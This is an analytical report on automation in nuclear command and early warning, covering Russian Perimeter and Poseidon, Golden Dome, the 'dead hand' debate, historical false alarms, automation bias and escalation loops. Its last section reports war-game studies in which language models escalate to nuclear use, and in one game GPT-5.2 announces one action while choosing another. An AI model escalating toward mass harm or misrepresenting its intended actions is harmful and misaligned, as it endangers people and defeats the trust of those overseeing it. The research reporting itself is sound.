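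The US missile defense system of 2018 did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. It had 44 long-range interceptors. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, a common planning assumption, it could engage 11 warheads, and Russia had more than a thousand on its missiles and bombers. Poseidon makes more sense as a hedge against a much better system that the United States might build later. Russian planners could have thought such a system unlikely and still paid for protection against it.

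Putin had other reasons to show off new weapons. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* notes that he gave the speech less than three weeks before a presidential election and spent a third of it on the weapons. It argues that he was mainly addressing Russian voters. The idea of a giant nuclear torpedo is older than any missile shield, so missile defence doesn't explain its origin, though it may explain why Russia revived it.

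Until January 2025, official American policy was to defend the country against "rogue" states such as North Korea and against accidental launches. That month, President Trump's executive order *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), published in the Federal Register, called for a shield against Russia and China too, with interceptors in space. Trump later renamed the shield Golden Dome. In September 2025, Putin said that space-based interceptors "could nullify our efforts to maintain the status quo" in strategic weapons and that Russia would respond, according to CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*. He announced the Poseidon test about five weeks later. Russia can't have developed the weapon in that time, but Putin may have timed the announcement as a response.

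The US executive order on Golden Dome justifies the missile shield partly by citing rivals' "next-generation delivery systems", and Putin cites the shield to justify Russia's. But the order covers only attacks through the air or space, so Golden Dome would not stop Poseidon, which travels underwater.

The shield might not stop a large missile attack either. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a shield like the one in the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Trump had said $175 billion, and the general in charge later raised this to $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that even the trillion-dollar version could handle only a small attack from Russia or China and that a full-scale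 attack could overwhelm it. The budget office also warned that the shield could lead a major power to plan larger attacks, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system*. Russia could do this by putting more warheads on its existing missiles. No treaty has prevented that since New START, the last limit on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

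The United States may not build the whole system. In October 2026, senators on both the budget and the military side doubted whether it would work and what it would cost (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). The next month, a Republican-led Senate committee cut Trump's $17 billion request in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director said the same week that work was continuing with money from the previous year (Minadeo, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*). Russian planners have to decide how to respond years before they know what the system will be able to do.

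### Should America copy the Dead Hand?

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed an automated system for ordering nuclear retaliation. They argued that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to decide. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive in six minutes.

Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives: the United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, or put missiles close to its rivals so that they faced the same time pressure and agreed to negotiate. They saw drawbacks in all three and suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response from options the president had already approved, and order it. This system would go further than Perimeter's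 launch rule because it would also assess what kind of attack was under way. Lowther and McGiffin did not insist on it, and wrote that their main concern was to make people face the problem of shrinking decision time.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new Russian weapons hardly changed the problem. Avangard, a glider carried aloft by a long-range missile, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary warhead, so it would give the president more time. Poseidon could destroy a port but could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters, which is inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched from submarines near Washington were a serious threat, but had been for decades.

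O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with wartime data. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, but Go players can see every piece, while in a war the enemy would feed false information to American sensors and destroy some of them. O'Brien preferred simpler protection, such as more mobile command posts or a presidential plane that can refuel in the air.

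*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes the proposal in more detail. In peacetime, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During an attack, the system would remind the president of that choice in manual mode and carry it out in automatic mode. In a crisis, the president could tell an adversary that the system was on. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree before the system passed on a warning, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

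This last safeguard is sensible, but it undermines the argument for automation. The algorithms are most likely to disagree when the evidence is ambiguous, and a person would then have to resolve the disagreement in the same few minutes that Lowther and McGiffin considered too short for a human decision. If the algorithms all agreed because they had received the same false data, nobody would step in.

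The proposal attracted attention but little official support. Field (2019) covered it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* under a headline that began "Strangelove redux", and American policy has since moved towards promising human control. Lowther and McGiffin cited Perimeter, including a Russian general's statement that it had been improved, but mainly as a precedent. Their argument depends on fast missiles and would be much the same if Perimeter had never existed.

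### How good is Russia's military AI?

Russia's leaders have been open about their ambitions in AI. Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and the bill introduced in November 2026 would assign the Krylov centre to develop AI-powered naval weapons. But in a study for the Pentagon, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) found that Russia lagged behind the leading countries. State-owned companies and federal money dominated its AI work, which some Russians feared would discourage risk-taking, and many specialists had left for better-paid jobs abroad.

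The war in Ukraine made some of these problems worse. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the IT workforce, had left the country that year. Tortoise Media's 2024 index of national AI capacity ranked Russia 31st out of 83 countries.

Export controls have also made it hard for Russia to get advanced chips. In 2024 a Russian official announced the country's first home-built machine for printing chips. It could make features of 350 nanometres, which leading manufacturers achieved in the mid-1990s. Russia gets some advanced chips through smuggling and resale. Bloomberg reported that an Indian company shipped 1,111 advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August 2024. At eight chips per server, that is nearly 8,900 chips. By comparison, Elon Musk's xAI was running about 100,000 in a single data centre by the end of that year.

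Russia doesn't publish a total for military AI spending, and much of its defence budget is secret. But it can't come close to matching American investment in large models. Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, while Russia planned to spend about $145 billion on its entire armed forces in 2025.

Russia's weakness in AI matters less for weapons that need only a small model and a cheap computer, such as a drone that recognises tanks. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said it had found a small Nvidia computer in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can pick its own targets. Russia could similarly add a neural network to a torpedo or a radar without a large data centre. Its weakness in AI makes an advanced "thinking" Perimeter less believable, but it doesn't rule out machine learning in a smaller role.

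Edmonds and colleagues also found signs of a security dilemma in Russian military debates. Most Russian specialists wanted to keep a human operator involved, but some expected fully autonomous warfare, partly because of what they thought the United States intended. American officials have had the same worry about their rivals. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals let machines make decisions faster than people, "even if they're bad".

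### Is "AI arms race" the right name?

Scharre argues there is no AI arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most of the money comes from companies that don't make weapons. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. According to a summary by Rodriguez, Scharre more recently put AI's share at about 1 per cent and said the real contest is over which armed forces can adopt the technology successfully.

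AI's small share of the Pentagon's budget doesn't settle whether there is an arms race. Doubling AI spending in 2021 would have raised the total budget by only 0.7 per cent, so AI could hardly have caused an arms race by Wallace's measure, however fast spending on it grew. Historians don't apply this test to the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, when both countries competed over one kind of ship. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Growth from $5 billion to $13.4 billion in six years would be about 18 per cent a year before inflation, which is within the range for an arms race. But the two figures count different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

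The other objection to the term "arms race" is that it could be self-fulfilling. If officials believe they are in a race, they may put weapons into service before testing them properly, and their rivals may respond by doing the same. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet deadlines, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme faced this pressure even though no foreign rival was racing to build an Osprey, so competition would add to a pressure that already exists.

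Some officials now openly accept this trade-off. According to Lawfare, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that military AI "is going to be a race" in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (AI that doesn't do quite what people want).

The best reply to Scharre is that much of the military competition is visible. Russia has formed a regiment of uncrewed naval vehicles, Australia has ordered dozens of Ghost Sharks, and China has paraded large underwater drones through Beijing. It is harder to tell who is ahead. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that people can support almost any conclusion by choosing among measures such as military systems in service, research spending and use by businesses. It argues that the mixed data point to an American lead.

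The term "arms race" therefore seems to fit the competition in uncrewed weapons, where countries can count each other's vehicles and respond. It fits AI in nuclear command poorly, where outsiders can see almost nothing and nobody has shown that one country's software led another to buy its own.

### Which responses can be linked to a claim?

A claim is more likely to have caused a response if the response came soon afterwards, officials gave the claim as their reason, and the response would help against the claimed weapon. Few cases meet all three conditions.

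| Response | Possible cause | How strong is the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster production of Polaris and Minuteman, 1961 | Soviet boasts and high American estimates | Strong for the timing, weaker for the final size, since both programmes already existed |
| Poseidon | American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty | Fairly strong: Putin gave this reason and the weapon avoids missile defences, but the idea is older |
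| Trump's call for nuclear testing, October 2025 | Putin's announcements of new weapons tests | Close in time, but a poor match |
| Golden Dome | New Russian and Chinese weapons in general | Partial: the order cites them, but national missile defence has been an American ambition since the 1980s |
| Proposal for an American dead hand, 2019 | Faster missiles, with Perimeter as a precedent | Weak for Perimeter, and the government did not adopt it |
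| AI in American early warning | No specific foreign claim | Would probably have happened anyway, because there is too much sensor data for people to analyse |

The best recent example of a quick reaction is Trump's call for nuclear testing, which he made on social media the day after Putin announced the Poseidon test. Trump referred to other countries' testing programmes, but Putin had described a test of a reactor-powered engine, not a nuclear explosion, so exploding an American warhead would not have countered it. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* dismisses the Russian announcements as theatre, but they can still provoke a response if a president takes them seriously or finds them useful.

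Russia would probably have rebuilt the Kosvinsky bunker anyway, since Putin reportedly ordered its new control component long before the current AI competition.

Even if foreign planners believe the claim that AI controls Perimeter, it is unlikely to lead them to buy anything new. An adversary worried about Perimeter could try to jam the command missiles, or could avoid attacking Moscow so that Russia's leaders stayed in contact with their forces. Both options would make as much sense if officers in a bunker controlled the system as if a neural network did. In terms of the hedging example, the AI claim raises neither the loss nor the value of any countermeasure.

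## How could automation turn a false alarm or a clash at sea into nuclear war?

Automation is more likely to help start a nuclear war by misleading or hurrying people than by firing missiles itself. This could happen in four main ways. People could accept a false warning as real, or have too little time to check one. Two automated systems could react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. A government could also mistake a conventional or cyber attack for an attack on its nuclear command. People have recognised each of the many past false warnings before anyone launched a weapon, though sometimes slowly and for reasons that might not hold in a crisis.

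### What happened in June 1980?

A false warning can cause a war only if a machine reports an attack that isn't happening, staff judge the report credible and pass it to a leader, and the leader orders a launch before any warhead lands. On 3 June 1980, American staff took a false report seriously enough to prepare bombers for take-off.

Podvig reconstructed the night minute by minute in a 2023 post on the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. At about 2:25 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first reading, a display at the Pentagon began showing 200 submarine missiles, and later 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

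The satellites and radars had detected nothing. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that analysed their data, constantly sent the other command posts a message to test the lines. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 47-cent computer chip was turning some of the zeros into twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff couldn't see the error.

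Three days later, the false warnings came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again.

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alerts and concluded in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the United States was "in no way" close to starting a nuclear war. Staff had good reasons to disbelieve the displays, which followed no logical pattern and differed from one command post to another. According to Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information, though he also admitted that the automated equipment might mislead people again.

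The number of alarms that staff dismissed supports this view. From January 1979 to June 1980, staff held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and 147 about detections that might threaten North America. Only four alarms reached the next level, which brings in officers as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and none reached the level that brings in the president.

Podvig is less reassured. By one official chronology, NORAD reported at 2:28, three minutes after the first reading, that no sensor had detected anything. Yet at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called one of those four senior conferences, and a flying command post in the Pacific took off. The conference ended at 2:57, so people took 29 minutes to act fully on NORAD's correct report. In Blair's timeline for a real attack, the president would have had to decide by minute 17.

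Podvig asks readers to imagine that the misleading screen had shown a sophisticated AI program's assessment instead of a row of numbers. A phone call to headquarters might not have helped, because headquarters might not have known how the program reached its conclusion.

### Did Stanislav Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

On 26 September 1983, software processing data from a Soviet satellite reported an American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, saw that the satellite's picture did not confirm the launches and reported the alert as false. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more missiles, and knew the system was new. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

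Messmer writes that Petrov "saved the world". In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) considers the danger somewhat exaggerated. The alarm had apparently gone automatically up to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly. There is no evidence that officers there were considering acting on it, and they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. Podvig thinks the leadership would at most have issued the preliminary command.

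The heroic version also assumes that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning. An earlier post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) disputes that assumption, but this is the weakest of Podvig's qualifications because Korobushin contradicted it.

In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent a mistaken preliminary command to about thirty command centres, and only one missile division obeyed it. Podvig notes that Yarynich, who described the incident, used "preliminary command" in a different sense, to mean an order to raise readiness. It would not have enabled a launch order even if every unit had obeyed.

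In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling headquarters. The General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China. A command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

Podvig thinks Soviet officers dismissed false alarms partly because they expected a nuclear war to come only after a long crisis, and partly because they knew their equipment was unreliable. The first reason doesn't apply during a serious crisis, and the second would no longer apply if the equipment became good enough to trust.

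### How much should a second sensor reassure a president?

Suppose a real attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any day, and a sensor catches 99.9 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the sensor would report roughly one real attack and 100 false ones. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real because attacks are so rare, and most of a submarine detector's contacts would be false for the same reason.

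A second, equally good sensor with independent errors would confirm almost every real attack but only one in 1,000 false alarms. The table also shows the case where a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors.

| What raises the alarm | Real alarms in 100,000 days | False alarms in 100,000 days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 100 | 1% |
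| Two independent sensors | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Two sensors with some shared causes | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The probability that a double alarm is real is *pd*²/(*pd*² + (1 − *p*)*F*), where *p* is the daily chance of an attack, *d* is the chance that a sensor detects it and *F* is the daily chance that both sensors give false alarms. For independent sensors, *F* is 0.001², or one in a million. With the shared causes, it is 0.0001 + 0.0009², about 100 times as high.

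In November 1979 somebody accidentally introduced simulated attack data into NORAD's computer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the same attack appeared at all four main American command centres, so it did not look like a local fault. The air defences launched at least ten fighters. According to a memo to the president published by the National Security Archive, the system was designed to pass such warnings on automatically. Four screens were no better evidence than one, because all four showed the same computer's output. Petrov's test would also have failed, because the data showed an all-out attack.

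The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a leader in a crisis thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that day, an alarm from a single sensor looks 91 per cent likely to be real. If fear has led the leader to overestimate the risk, and the chance is still 1 in 100,000, the correct figure is 1 per cent. Software that displays "91 per cent" has to assume some chance of an attack before the alarm, and the person reading the screen may not know what that assumption is.

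### Do people trust the machine too much?

The best evidence on automation bias in a military task comes from two experiments with pictures of aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes the first, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether each plane belonged to their own side or the enemy. When they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, they changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. People with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most, perhaps because they knew what it could do but not how it fails.

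Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. When the AI was wrong on an easier picture, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates adjust for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. (As a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong, the figures were 3.9 and 9.0 per cent.)

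Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it, because the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right. The public got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The estimates adjust for practice scores, though perhaps not perfectly.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that an adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" (8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent). Paying attention to testing is sensible, but the advice in this experiment was right or wrong at random, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. Any government will say it has tested its missile-warning software extensively.

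People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the calculation seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Each cadet saw five easier pictures. Across all the cadets, four out of nine of these pictures came with AI advice, which makes about 524 trials, close to the 516 used in the calculation.

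Both errors have happened. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. According to Messmer, American Patriot missile systems shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though people were in the loop.

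Neither experiment reproduces the pressure of a nuclear warning. They also tested only whether people accept bad advice, not whether they miss something because the machine gave no alert. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. A warning system that is wrong once in ten years could therefore be more dangerous when it fails than one that is wrong every week, because its operators would have had little practice in doubting it.

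### What if there is less time to check?

Less decision time can turn a harmless false alarm into a dangerous one. Suppose a rival moves its missiles closer, and warning staff adopt faster software to keep up. The leader receives the software's conclusion with no time to look at the evidence. If the conclusion is wrong, the leader may have to decide before anyone finds out. Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, a book extract with a misleading title, describes a similar pattern in the Cold War, when the need for speed made automation attractive even though it tended to fail.

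Suppose, to use invented numbers, that staff take five minutes on average to find an error and are equally likely to find it in each minute they keep looking. The chance that they still haven't found it after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/5), so they would miss about 5 per cent of errors if they had 15 minutes and about 55 per cent if they had three. If better software cut the average to one minute, they would miss about 5 per cent with a three-minute deadline.

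Faster checking can therefore make up for a shorter deadline. Software that produces warnings more quickly helps only if it also helps staff find mistakes, and the benefit disappears if leaders respond by planning to decide sooner.

Procedures also matter. In June 1980 the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of a missile attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings before alerting the bombers. This check needed no new technology because those readings were already on display.

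### Could two automated systems drive each other towards war?

American crews started their engines in 1980 so they could escape an attack, but a Soviet officer who noticed might have thought they were preparing to launch one. If software on each side raised its own country's alert level whenever the other's rose, a single false reading could start a loop in which each side took the other's reaction as confirmation that the danger was real.

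Whether the loop dies out depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose country A raises its alert by *a* for every unit that B adds, and B raises its alert by *b* for every unit that A adds. If *ab* is less than 1, a one-unit error in A's system eventually raises A's alert by 1/(1 − *ab*) units. With *a* and *b* both at 0.8, this is about 2.8 units. If both are 1.1, each increase is 21 per cent larger than the last until the alert reaches its maximum.

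In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon accidentally drove up each other's prices, though each followed a fixed rule that was reasonable on its own. One program set its price for a textbook about flies at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.2706 times the first's. Each full round raised the prices by about 27 per cent, and the book reached more than $23 million before anyone intervened.

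Speed makes such a loop harder to stop. If people take ten minutes over each reaction, six reactions take an hour, which leaves time for a phone call, but software that takes ten seconds over each would finish all six in a minute.

This is the most speculative of the four pathways. No nuclear state is known to have tied its alert level directly to a rival's. The closest public sign of such a link is the Pentagon's request for missile-threat software that can send its output to other machines, which might not involve nuclear alerts. Bombers and submarines take minutes or hours to move, however fast the software is, so people would usually have some chance to interrupt the cycle of rising alerts.

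### When does an ordinary attack look like a nuclear one?

Some satellites, radars and radio links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and an enemy might attack one to win a conventional battle. The country that loses it is less able to detect threats or communicate, and has to judge whether the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike. If it decides this is likely, it may put its nuclear forces on alert, give commanders permission to retaliate or even consider striking first. Jones (2024), who works on policy for the Pentagon's national command systems, warns that a country may respond to an attack on its nuclear command with both conventional and nuclear plans.

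A cyber attack is even harder to interpret. An intruder who only wants to read messages may need the same access as one who wants to block a launch order. An ordinary fault can also look like sabotage. After the 1980 alarms, Hart and Goldwater asked whether staff could cope with a real attack that began with stray data in the warning system. But Podvig points out in his post that training officers to expect such an attack could affect their judgement, so that they might mistake a broken chip for the first sign of war.

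Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine increases the ambiguity. It allows for nuclear use in response to reliable data about a massive launch of aircraft or missiles, and it doesn't explicitly require the attack to be nuclear. Podvig thinks the vagueness is probably deliberate, and it isn't clear whether Russia has changed its procedures to match.

There is some evidence that leaders can tell a conventional attack on a radar from preparation for a nuclear strike. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Its leaders knew who had attacked the radar and that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons. A program with a rule such as "in wartime, treat the loss of a radar as preparation for a nuclear strike" would have lacked this context unless someone had included it. The attack would not have met Perimeter's rule,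 which also requires nuclear explosions.

### A hypothetical collision near a missile submarine

The following encounter is invented. Countries A and B both have nuclear weapons, relations are tense, and neither plans to attack.

| Time | What happens | Part played by automation |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | An uncrewed underwater vehicle from A, mapping the seabed, enters waters where B hides a missile submarine | The vehicle follows a programmed route and is too deep to receive orders |
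| 02:20 | An uncrewed guard vehicle from B moves to block it | Software has labelled the visitor a probable submarine hunter |
| 02:25 | The visitor turns away and happens to head towards the submarine | A rule for avoiding obstacles |
| 02:30 | The vehicles collide and both sink | No crew survives to explain what happened |
| 04:00 | Both miss their scheduled reports | Each side's software estimates that an enemy attack is the likeliest cause |
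| 05:00 | B sends ships to protect its submarine and orders others out of port | Staff rely on the software's estimate |
| 06:30 | A sends aircraft that can hunt submarines | Image-recognition software has reported that B's fleet is preparing for war |
| 07:00 | B detects the aircraft | They seem to confirm the 04:00 estimate |

By 07:00, B's leaders may believe that A is trying to destroy their second-strike forces. They could put land-based missiles on higher alert, which A would see as another threat. They could also telephone A. The machines act faster than people only in the first half hour, when the worst they can do is sink each other. After that, the danger comes from each government's false beliefs, which it has several hours to correct.

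The scenario still needs many more steps to reach nuclear war, and misleading software could greatly raise the overall risk by making each step modestly more likely. If there were six steps, each with an even chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of war would be about 1.6 per cent. If the software raised the chance of each step to 70 per cent, the chance of war would be nearly 12 per cent.

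Two incidents suggest that governments can stay calm when they lose uncrewed vehicles. China seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it five days later. When Iran shot down an uncrewed American aircraft in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be disproportionate. But neither incident threatened anyone's nuclear forces. Navies may also be tempted to send an uncrewed vehicle closer to a missile submarine than they would send a crew, because losing it would matter less.

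### Would better sensing prevent false alarms?

The false alarms support Podvig's view that automating the assessment of warnings is more worrying than automation in the Russian bunker, because every later decision depends on that assessment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly warns that an AI mistake could lead to disaster even if humans control the final decision.

Messmer's main counter-argument is that AI could recognise patterns faster than people and leave leaders more time to calm a crisis. Past incidents give some idea of how much this would help.

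| Incident | Source of the problem | Would better sensing have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet alert order, mid-1970s | Technical malfunction in the command system | No |
| Soviet alarm, January 1978 | Training program run without notice | No |
| Soviet alarm, March 1979 | Computer treated a missile path used for calibration as a real attack | No |
| American alarm, October 1979 | Radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile | Yes |
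| American alarm, November 1979 | Simulated data in NORAD's computer | No |
| American alarm, March 1980 | A Soviet training launch appeared threatening | Perhaps |
| American alarms, June 1980 | Faulty chip in communications equipment | No |
| Soviet alarm, September 1983 | Software misread a satellite signal | Yes |
| Russian alarm, January 1995 | Norway's notice of a research rocket probably didn't reach the radar operators | Perhaps |

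Better sensing would clearly have helped in only two of the nine cases. In most of the others, the sensors worked properly and the mistake came from a computer, a message or a person. But the list leaves out the routine alarms that staff dismissed. Nearly all of these began when a sensor detected something real, such as a heat source that looked like a missile. Software that recognised more of these false alarms would give staff fewer distractions.

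The improvement could also backfire if several sensors relied on the same software. Suppose new software cut each sensor's false alarms from one day in 1,000 to one in 10,000, but half of the remaining errors affected both sensors at once. There would be about five false double alarms in 100,000 days, compared with 0.1 for the older, independent pair. About 17 per cent of double alarms would be real, down from 91 per cent. AI in early warning may therefore be safest as a separate check that looks for faults and compares the assessment with the original data, without replacing either sensor's processing.

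Podvig also argues that procedures reflect what their designers expect to happen. On 6 June 1980, the officers assessing the second false warning formally ended their conference after about two minutes. Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for another 13 minutes, even though everyone knew that the system had produced the same kind of error three days earlier. Its procedures assumed that a Soviet attack could come at any minute, and a more accurate sensor would not have changed that assumption.

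## What do AI models do in simulated nuclear crises?

Language models playing national leaders often threaten nuclear war, and in some experiments they readily start one. How often they do so depends heavily on the rules and wording of the game. In a 2026 tournament, 20 of 21 games reached a level that the study counted as nuclear use. In a test later that year, each of eight models chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers about crises. No public evidence connects any of these models to a real launch system.

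These experiments are turn-based games played in writing. A researcher tells a model which country it leads, describes the crisis and usually lists the possible actions, from a diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. A second model often plays the rival. After each turn, a program calculates the result and sends it to each model, which then chooses its next move.

### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, one at a time, by putting copies of the model in charge of eight invented countries. Each copy chose from 27 kinds of action over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Some began arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

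*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked for a team's decision directly or had the model write out the team's discussion first. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models are quicker than experts to use nuclear weapons.

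### The 2026 tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed experiment so far with AI models in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

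On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at once. Payne arranged the 30 possible actions on a ladder numbered from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the capital and other cities), with a return to the starting line at 0 and a first tactical nuclear strike at 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. To imitate accidents, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing an action at the nuclear levels with one up to three rungs higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

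The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels in its 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two appearances. The figures include accidental escalation.

| Model | 450 or above | 850 or above (threats to destroy cities) | 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

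Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident after making a less extreme choice. Claude never reached it, but 14 games are too few to establish a firm limit. If its true rate were 19 per cent per game, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all-out nuclear war in 14 independent games.

The study's best-known figure, that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear use, may be too high because Payne counted every game that reached rung 450 or above, and two of those rungs, 850 and 950, are threats. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made a threat this severe before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these came from three games in which no one ever used one, the correct figure would be 17 of 21 games, or 81 per cent. Payne's university, King's College London, more safely described the 95 per cent as threats.

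None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting line, which they chose 6.9 per cent of the time.

Nuclear weapons also rarely made a rival back down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after an enemy used them, but that figure covers all 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up, including mere alerts. The rate was lower after actions at 450 or above. The study gives it as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 of 28) in another.

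### What did a deadline change?

Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when whoever held more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached level 450 in only one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

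The deadline may not explain all of this, because the deadline games also had different stories. In one, the models read that a nuclear attack was imminent and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that losing would mean the destruction of their political system and that "all options must be considered". A model that used nuclear weapons in these games may simply have been following the prompt. But GPT-5.2 also reached at least 450 in both of its games about mining rights, where the prompt didn't mention nuclear weapons, so the deadline probably mattered.

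Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's training to avoid harmful answers made it reluctant, but not unable, to escalate. Outsiders can't confirm this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

### The last three turns of one game

In one 20-turn game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, each side was told in the prompt that the other was trying to overthrow its government. GPT-5.2 was behind on territory near the end.

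| Turn | What GPT-5.2 announced | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | The same |
| 18 | Threaten Gemini's forces with nuclear attack (350) | A major conventional assault (80) |
| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | Chose the same, but an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war (1,000) |

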